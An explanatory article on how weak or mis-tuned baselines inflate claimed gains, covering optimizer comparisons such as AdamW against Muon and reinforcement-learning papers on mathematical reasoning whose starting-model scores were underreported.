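Researchers are even more tempted to copy a baseline's settings from an earlier paper when they work with language models, because a single training run can keep many processors busy for days. Those who invent a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, nearly always compare it with AdamW. Many groups have reported optimizers that train language models twice as fast as AdamW, yet for years the developers of large models mostly kept using AdamW.

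### What an optimizer does

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Each training step calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss on a batch of text. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights.

AdamW, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, describes as the reference optimizer for most language-model training, keeps two running averages for each weight:

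m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = w − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η × λ × w

Here w is the weight and g is its gradient. m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from them. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so AdamW uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ) after t steps. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The learning rate is η, and the weight decay λ shrinks the weight slightly at each step.

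Dividing by √v̂ makes the step depend on how consistent the gradient is instead of how large it is. If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.001 and the weight moves by about η. It would move just as far if the gradient were always 10. If the gradient kept switching between 10 and −10, m̂ would be close to zero and the weight would hardly move.

AdamW treats each weight separately, while Muon, its best-known alternative, works on whole matrices of weights. Muon takes a running average of a matrix's gradient and rescales it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. If the average has size 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes the weights by about the learning rate in both. AdamW normally still updates some parts of the model, such as the token embedding table.

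A "2x speedup" usually means that the new optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW with half the training tokens. To measure this, researchers can train AdamW on several amounts of data and fit a curve such as

loss = a × D^(−b) + c

where D is the number of tokens and a, b and c are fitted numbers. If the new optimizer reaches some loss after D_new tokens, the curve gives the number D_AdamW that AdamW would need, and the speedup is D_AdamW / D_new.

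The curve of loss against computation is very flat, so a small difference in loss translates into a large speedup. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 2% change in loss can amount to a 40% change in estimated computation. Slight undertuning can therefore make AdamW look far slower than it is.

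### A 2x speedup from the learning rate alone

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of the reported speedups to a widely copied training recipe from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. The recipe used a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million weights. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as had been claimed for many of the new optimizers.

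In their own searches, the best learning rate for a model with 130 million weights was 0.008, about 13 times the recipe's. Doubling it to 0.016 raised the loss only from 3.529 to 3.538, but at 0.032 training failed and the loss ended at 7.781. Someone who has seen a run fail like this may well choose a lower learning rate, which makes AdamW train slowly.

The table compares some published claims with the speedups that Wen and colleagues measured over a tuned AdamW.

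| Optimizer | Reported speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2x | not significant below 0.5 billion weights |
| MARS | 2x | below 1.2x on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | below 1.2x on average |
| Muon | 1.3x to 2x | at most 1.4x, falling to about 1.1x |
| SOAP | 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.3x, falling to about 1.1x |

SOAP's developers tuned AdamW's hyperparameters separately, and their claimed speedup came closest to the measured value. The developers of the Kimi models, who claimed a 2x speedup for Muon, used learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 for AdamW.

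A carefully tuned baseline can still be weak. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software shuffled the training text incompletely, which made high learning rates unstable. AdamW was well tuned for that software but still much slower than it could have been with proper shuffling.

### Tuning eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. A 2022 study estimated that this ratio of data to model size makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. Developers often train on much more data, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use.

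For each optimizer, they started from settings like those in its original paper. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried a list of values for it, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They went through the hyperparameters repeatedly until no change helped. AdamW had eight hyperparameters to tune, including the batch size and the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. In one search, doubling the warmup and halving the batch size reduced AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

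They ran this full search in six combinations of model size and data. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between combinations. For the 1.2-billion-weight models, they mostly predicted the settings with formulas fitted to the earlier results. A full search for AdamW at that size, with the smallest amount of data, improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

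Changing one setting at a time can miss improvements that require changing two together. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, points out that good combinations of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal. Halving the learning rate or doubling the weight decay alone might raise the loss, while doing both lowers it. The search was still far more thorough than copying a recipe, and it applied the same rule to every optimizer.

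No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon, were the fastest, but in models with 1.2 billion weights even their advantage was small, judging by validation loss.

| Data (multiples of Chinchilla-optimal) | AdamW | NAdamW | SOAP | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 |
| 2 | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 |
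| 4 | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 |
| 8 | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 |

With four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, Muon's loss was 0.007 below AdamW's. Doubling the data lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035, so AdamW would have needed about 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as much data to match Muon, which makes Muon's speedup about 1.15. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, Muon's lead was 0.004, hardly more than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues treated as too small to matter when tuning. NAdamW, which slightly changes how AdamW averages gradients, did almost as well as Muon there. Muon's lower loss didn't lead to a higher average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

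The results also show how much a weak baseline would have exaggerated Muon's lead. With the smallest amount of data, AdamW did best with a weight decay of 0.2, and Muon's loss was 0.019 lower. With the conventional weight decay of 0.1, AdamW's loss would have been 2.916 and Muon's lead 0.030. With no weight decay, AdamW's loss would have been 2.946 and Muon's lead 0.060.

### Why the same settings can be unfair

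Some researchers give every optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay. This can make the comparison unfair because the best settings differ between optimizers, just as the best embedding size differs between recommenders. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory than AdamW, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Using either value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

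The formulas suggest one reason for the difference. Lion moves every weight by exactly η, up or down, whereas AdamW moves a weight less when its gradient is inconsistent. Lion may therefore need a lower learning rate. But both optimizers shrink each weight by the fraction η × λ per step, so a lower learning rate also weakens the shrinking. For example, if AdamW has a learning rate of 0.006 and a weight decay of 0.1, it shrinks the weights by 0.06% per step. Lion with a learning rate of 0.001 would need a weight decay of 0.6 to shrink them as much.

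The best weight decay also depends on the length of training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that AdamW, Lion and a similar optimizer called Signum all did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than AdamW did with 0.1, except in the longest runs. Someone who compared Lion at 0.5 with AdamW at 0.1 in a short run could easily credit Lion with an advantage that came from the weight decay.

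Default settings in popular software can determine which optimizer wins in the same way. SOAP beat AdamW in experiments that used very little weight decay, lowered the learning rate during training only to a tenth of its peak, and added an extra penalty to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall further and removed the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million weights.

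The same problem now affects comparisons between versions of Muon. Xin tested a version that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls, using tiny models with 1.9 million active weights. When both versions used the same settings, the new one appeared to reduce computation by a factor of 1.52. After the learning rate and weight decay were tuned for each version, the factor was 1.03. In the shared settings, the product of the learning rate and weight decay was about four times too large for the new version and five times too large for the ordinary one.

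### Rankings that flip before training ends

Comparing two optimizers halfway through training saves a lot of computation, but their ranking may change by the end. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards zero. While it is high, each step overshoots a little and the weights keep bouncing around good values. As it falls, the weights settle and the loss drops. An optimizer with a higher learning rate may look worse halfway through because more of its loss comes from this bouncing, then improve more as the weights settle.

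Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross more than once while the learning rate fell. A poorly chosen weight decay could also make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. They note that one of the Kimi developers' comparisons used models whose learning rates had not fully decayed, which may have favoured Muon.

To measure results for a short training run, researchers therefore need a separate run in which the learning rate falls to its final value by the end. They can't use a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run, because the learning rate is still high at that point.

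Even among properly finished runs, the ranking of optimizers can change with training length. Muon was the best optimizer for small models at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. These reversals are sometimes tiny. At 16 times the optimal amount, SOAP beat Muon on the 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 2.990 against 2.991.

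Wen and colleagues report that NAdamW beat Muon on the smallest model with 16 times the data, but this reversal depends on the learning rate. In their detailed results, NAdamW has a loss of 3.200 and Muon 3.202 at a learning rate of 0.008, but Muon beats NAdamW with a loss of 3.192 at half that rate.

### A second benchmark that ranked Muon lower

Semenov and colleagues also tuned carefully, training about 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU hours. They mostly tuned each optimizer on close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, then reused the settings for longer runs with some retuning. On a model with 720 million weights, MARS and AdEMAMix clearly performed best, and Muon ranked lower. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW with an extra, slower average of past gradients.

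Part of the disagreement is about what counts as Muon. The original version applied no weight decay to the matrices it trained, and it fell further behind as the models grew. A version with weight decay, which Semenov and colleagues call D-Muon, did much better and was consistent in all their settings. Wen and colleagues also used weight decay, so D-Muon is the proper comparison, and it still ranked below MARS and AdEMAMix.

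Wen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to batch size. Semenov's group used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned experiments on small models, while Wen's group used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier because they average over less text. MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce that noise, so they should have a bigger advantage when batches are small. Wen's group used large batches partly because smaller ones would not have kept its 128 processors busy.

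This explanation does not fit well with Semenov and colleagues' results for MARS. MARS did badly with the smallest batches, improved when they grew to 131,000 tokens, and ranked second at 262,000. AdEMAMix did lead with small batches, but Wen's group did not test it, so its rank cannot be compared between the two benchmarks.

The second part of the explanation, about learning rates, is more convincing. Semenov's group trained the 720-million-weight model with batches of a million tokens, so small batches cannot explain Muon's lower rank there. But they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and did not retune for every optimizer. Wen's group had searched more widely on a model with 520 million weights and generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. Wen's group also tuned separate learning rates for Muon's matrices and for the embeddings.

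Another experiment by Semenov and colleagues supports this account. They tried five learning rates on a small model, and D-Muon did best with the highest, 0.002, so an even higher rate might have worked better. But AdamW might also have improved with a higher rate, so the experiment doesn't show where D-Muon would have ranked. To settle the matter, somebody would have to test Muon, MARS and AdEMAMix together on large batches, with a wide range of learning rates for each.

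The benchmarks do agree that a tuned AdamW is hard to beat by much, that weight decay matters, and that MARS is somewhat better than AdamW. The AlgoPerf benchmark, which covers a wider range of tasks, also found an advantage for matrix-based optimizers.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink as models grow?

A speedup that falls from 1.4x to 1.1x at 1.2 billion weights might vanish in the much larger models that companies train. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the losses of AdamW and Muon and predicted that, at 7 billion weights with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, Muon would do slightly worse, with a loss of about 2.573 compared with 2.571 for AdamW. That 0.002 gap is smaller than the formulas' typical errors of 0.005 and 0.003 on the runs used to fit them, so the forecast is consistent with a small advantage for either optimizer.

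The strongest evidence that the speedup does not shrink with model size comes from Qiu and colleagues, who found a steady speedup of about 1.4x on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then used a rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Halving or doubling those settings on the larger models never improved the result. When they kept the settings fixed as the models grew, the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers quickly disappeared.

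Keeping the weight decay λ fixed as models get wider could put Muon at a disadvantage. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction by which the weights shrink at each step, η × λ, should fall in proportion to 1/width. AdamW's best learning rate η already falls roughly in that proportion, so λ can stay the same. For most of Muon's matrices, the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so λ has to fall instead. Tripling the width without changing λ therefore makes Muon's weight decay about three times too strong.

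For their largest model, which was three times as wide as their smallest, Wen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and tried at most two learning rates for each amount of data, but they ran a full hyperparameter search for AdamW at one of those amounts. In that search, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered AdamW's loss by 0.011, more than half of Muon's lead at the time. Some of the decline in Muon's speedup may therefore come from tuning the AdamW baseline more thoroughly than Muon, which is the reverse of the usual fault.

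The gap between 1.4x and 1.1x also narrows when the two studies are compared at the same amount of data. Qiu and colleagues used only the Chinchilla-optimal amount. With that much data, the losses in the table above imply a Muon speedup of about 1.2x at 1.2 billion weights.

A follow-up by some of the original researchers, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. The researchers then replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which rescales each matrix to its original overall size after every step. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4, so a setting tuned on a small model was less likely to be wrong for a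 large one.

They also trained a model with 8 billion weights on 159 billion tokens, close to the conditions of the earlier forecast for 7 billion weights. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. That is a large gap, but they chose the settings of both runs by hand, so it could partly reflect a weak baseline of the kind the original study had warned about. The result is also little evidence about ordinary Muon.

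### Evidence from the largest models

The developers of Kimi K2 trained it with a variant of Muon, and Xin reports that Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights. These decisions suggest that Muon works at a very large scale, but they don't show that it beats a tuned AdamW, because nobody trained the same models again with one. Even a small gain could justify the switch, since a 1.1x speedup saves about 9% of the training tokens, which is a lot of money on a large model.

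The most relevant direct comparison of Muon and AdamW is in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). It covers two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One has 30 billion weights, uses 3 billion per token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion weights, uses 8 billion per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW on tests of the finished models, with the largest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. Larger batches improved Muon's results further but not AdamW's.

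This is evidence against the idea that Muon falls behind AdamW once models are large enough. It doesn't show whether the advantage shrinks, because converting test scores into a token speedup requires a curve for AdamW. Batch size also complicates the question. Companies tend to use larger batches for larger models so that more processors can work at once, and Muon could gain from that even if its advantage at a fixed batch size were shrinking.

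The 2026 evidence therefore supports a real but modest advantage for Muon, but doesn't show that the advantage always shrinks as models grow. The decline in speedup to 1.1x is well documented for ordinary Muon with conventional weight decay, in models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Scaling the hyperparameters better with model size seems to prevent much of this decline, at least up to about that size.

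### Fewer tokens do not always mean less time

A token speedup ignores the time that the optimizer itself takes. The speedup by the clock is

time speedup = token speedup / relative time per step

Muon needs several extra matrix multiplications at each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that good software can keep the extra time below 10%. If a step takes 10% longer, a token speedup of 1.4x becomes a time speedup of about 1.27x, and 1.1x becomes no speedup.

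Poor software can make Muon much slower. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW was ahead on the language models when both had equal time. The experiments were small and did not cover training across many machines, where Muon's share of the running time could be quite different.

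The same trade-off appears in much larger models for generating images. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion weights, and its advantage showed no sign of vanishing. In wall-clock time, AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner at every size, but Muon's final loss was lower.

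Pretraining loss may also be the wrong measure for comparing optimizers. Developers normally fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models needed fewer tokens per weight for AdamW to overtake Muon. A company choosing an optimizer for a model it will fine-tune therefore needs to compare the fine-tuned models as well as the pretraining losses.

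## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: gains over an underreported starting model

Researchers who train a language model further after pretraining often use the model from before that training as their baseline. This comparison can be unfair even though they don't have to choose or program a rival. A language model's score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and extract its answers, and the extra training can raise the score just by fitting the model to the test.

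### How a test can miss correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers, usually giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the model's final number with the known answer. Researchers test the model before and after training, often on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, and tend to describe the increase in score as better reasoning.

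The program has to find the answer before it can check it. Many tests expect the answer in a marked box at the end of the solution. A model gets no credit if it solves the problem but leaves out the box, or if it reaches the length limit before it finishes. Roughly,

score = share of problems solved × share of those solutions that the program can read

Suppose a model solves 65% of the problems but the grading program can read only three-quarters of its correct solutions. Its score is 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%. If training only teaches it to put answers in the box, the score rises to 65% although the model is no better at mathematics. A clearer prompt might have raised the score as much without training.

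The prompt wording, the length limit and the rules for reading answers are hyperparameters of the starting model, because somebody has to choose them before using it. So are temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. Training may partly make up for poor settings. In that case, the experiment compares a model that has adapted to them with one that has not.

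In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that fixing the first sentence of a model's answers can greatly change its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics with about 7 billion weights, scored 49.4% on MATH500 with its default prompt. When they forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose to 64.4%, though the model could not run Python. The same opening cut the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore make a comparison unfair, just as using the same weight decay for every optimizer can.

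*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless lorem ipsum text raised its score by 19.4 points, more than any existing prompt the team tried.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, several research groups reported large gains from training methods that would be expected to help very little. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a single problem. Others rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers.

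*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers of this kind. It compared each paper's starting scores with the Qwen developers' own figures or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which measured many models with one standard procedure. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

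The table compares starting scores on MATH500, in percent.

| Starting model | Score in the original paper | Score from Hochlehnert and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 (Shao and colleagues) | 64.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 (Wang and colleagues) | 51.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 (Shao and colleagues) | 64.6 | 23.0 |

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points. From the better-measured starting score of 64.3%, the gain would be 6.5 points. Shao and colleagues also rewarded every answer that contained a filled box, right or wrong. The model then scored 63.2%, slightly below the 64.3% starting score.

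An underreported starting score exaggerates the gain from training, but it doesn't undermine comparisons between two trained models. Wang and colleagues reported that training on one problem took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%, and that training on 1,209 problems also gave 73.6%. Even if 36.0% is too low, the two trained models are still comparable because they were tested in the same way.

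The tie is less surprising because the training seems to have largely taught the model how to format its answers, and that may not take 1,209 problems. Wang and colleagues found that fixing the format may account for most of the gain from some single problems and for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. One of the problems that worked well on its own asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The recorded answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and the untrained model already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts.

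### Would a better test raise the trained models too?

The post by Chandak and colleagues compares scores from different test procedures, and a reader objected to this in the comments. A better procedure might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and the reported gains would then be about right. Running the starting and trained models through the same procedure would test this. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained models. The reader concluded only that the papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their claims.

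The 64% figure looks solid. The critique and the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues are not independent, since Prabhu helped write both, but two other research groups had also measured between 63% and 65% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up links to its models, so the check should be possible for that paper.

Chandak and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. They argued that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the starting model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding those takes almost no effort. This is a simple baseline, like linear regression, and a paper that leaves it out hasn't shown that the training was necessary.

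### Testing every model the same way

Hochlehnert and colleagues had already run the check on other released models. They used the same software and type of processor throughout, and scored answers with a program that recognises equivalent ways of writing them. They gave each model a suitable prompt format and its own best temperature and top-p. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens, but the Qwen2.5-Math models were limited to 4,096.

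They first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Much of this work used AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and AMC'23, a set of 40. One extra correct answer raises an AIME'24 score by 3.3 percentage points. A model with a 30% chance of solving each AIME'24 problem would average nine correct answers, but it could easily get seven (23%) or eleven (37%).

| What changed | How far the score moved |
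|---|---|
| Random seed | up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature | up to 15 points |
| Top-p | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Testing software | 0 and 4.5 points for the two models tested |

Reducing the output length limit also lowered scores, as did leaving out the usual prompt format for instruction-tuned models. Any of these changes could produce a gain as large as many papers report, so Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the small tests.

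They then compared trained models with their starting models. The table gives some of the results in percent. AIME'25 is the following year's competition, whose problems are less likely to be in the models' training data.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
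| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (start) | 64.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The first starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Reinforcement learning added little to it. Of the methods that started from this model, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across the tests.

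Open-RS3's published gain came from a high score for the trained model, whereas the papers in the critique had low scores for the starting model. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME'24, but Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured 30.9%, close to the 29.7% in the table. Published scores can also be too low. Tu and colleagues found that Polaris-7B scored 6 points lower than reported on AIME'24 but nearly 5 points higher on AMC'23.

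Under a better test, models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 12 to 15 points on MATH500, ending at 76% to 79%. Shao and colleagues had reported a similar final score, 78.5%, after training the same starting model with correct rewards, but a gain of 29 points. The better test therefore seems to raise the starting model's score by about 15 points and the trained models' scores by much less. This suggests that roughly half of the 29-point gain came from the low starting score, though the evidence is indirect because the trained models differ.

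The gains did not carry over well to AIME'25. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 problems but lost about 1 on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Memorization may also raise scores on the older tests. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still answered 58% of the MATH500 problems correctly, but none of the AIME'25 problems. The model had probably seen many of the MATH500 problems during pretraining.

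Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared the trained models with versions that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH500, above all three methods in the table, though LIMR and Oat-Zero scored much higher on AIME'24. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating the corresponding Qwen model on five of the six tests.

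Training on worked solutions gave larger and steadier gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, trained this way from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 88.3% on MATH500 and 26.0% on AIME'25. But it learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while reinforcement learning used only final answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one method makes better use of the same information.

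### Two bugs that weakened the standard method

Developers often train a model first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). Several groups proposed mixing imitation and rewards in a single stage instead, and reported that this beat the standard sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to two bugs in software that many researchers use for SFT.

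The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a package for training large models. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in a processor's memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces, calculates a gradient for each piece, and should add the gradients before changing the weights. From September 2024, if a user kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory to save space on the graphics processor, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimizer, and training continued without an error message. With eight pieces, the model would have learned from an eighth of the examples.

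The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, another package, averaged the loss. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all the tokens is 1.1, but the software would average the two averages and get 1.5. Each token in the short piece would then count nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each case. The scores are averages over six tests.

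| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separately written package | 53.8 |

The repaired software closely matches verl, which is good evidence that the fixes were right. The mixed methods were originally trained with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baseline.

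On six mathematics tests, SFT followed by RL now averaged 57.0%, compared with a reported 53.2% for SRFT, the best of five mixed methods. A shorter version with 50 steps of RL instead of 500 averaged 55.6% and needed less computation than either of the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran. On Llama-3.1-8B, which starts out weaker at mathematics, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% and the best mixed method averaged 21.5%.

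SRFT's advantage had a different cause, an undertuned baseline. The SRFT team trained its SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate that the other papers used. Limozin and colleagues found that SFT averaged 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the usual ones, which cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

These repairs do not rule out a benefit from the mixed methods. SRFT still did better on three tests outside mathematics, with 62.5% against 59.9%. Two of the five papers gave too little detail to confirm that their baselines had the bugs. None of these papers tested a mixed method on a model that had first gone through SFT properly, which Limozin and colleagues accept might help.

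The case also shows why agreement between papers can be weak evidence. Several groups reported that mixed methods beat SFT, but some used software with the same bug, and the Prefix-RFT paper copied its SFT scores from an earlier paper that had used the buggy software.

### When the surprising results are real

Random rewards can improve a model even though they carry no information about the answers. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should push the model equally in all directions. But the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, which was 20% in these experiments. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, while for a token with a probability of 0.85 the limit would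 be 1.02, which is impossible to reach. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model becomes more likely to do what it already tends to do.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing Python. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped on average. Random rewards do have an effect, but the forced opening sentence had already produced much of the same gain without training.

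Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, tested when such results hold. They proposed that weak training signals work only if the model can already solve the problems in some of its attempts. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts at a problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

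where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers in 8 attempts, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several kinds of reward. Operation is a set of problems that use newly invented mathematical symbols, and SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles. "Format" means the model was rewarded only for the form of its answer.

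| Model and test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

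The pattern mostly fits their proposal. Both models had a high pass@k on Operation, where even random rewards helped. On SynLogic, where both had a low pass@k, training on a single example had no effect and only correct rewards gave a large gain. Random rewards did lift Qwen from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, which fits the proposal less well. Training Qwen only to make wrong answers less likely showed the same contrast, raising its score to 68.7% on MATH500 but leaving it at 1.5% on SynLogic.

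The results on Operation also suggest that leaked test problems don't fully explain why random rewards help. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen completed 40.2% of the MATH500 problems word for word but none of the Operation problems, yet random rewards helped on both.

But Wu and colleagues also underreport Qwen's starting score on MATH500, giving 40.8% where Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Training with random rewards, format rewards or wrong answers treated as correct always left the model below 64.6%, so these results can't show that weak rewards improved on a well-prompted starting model.

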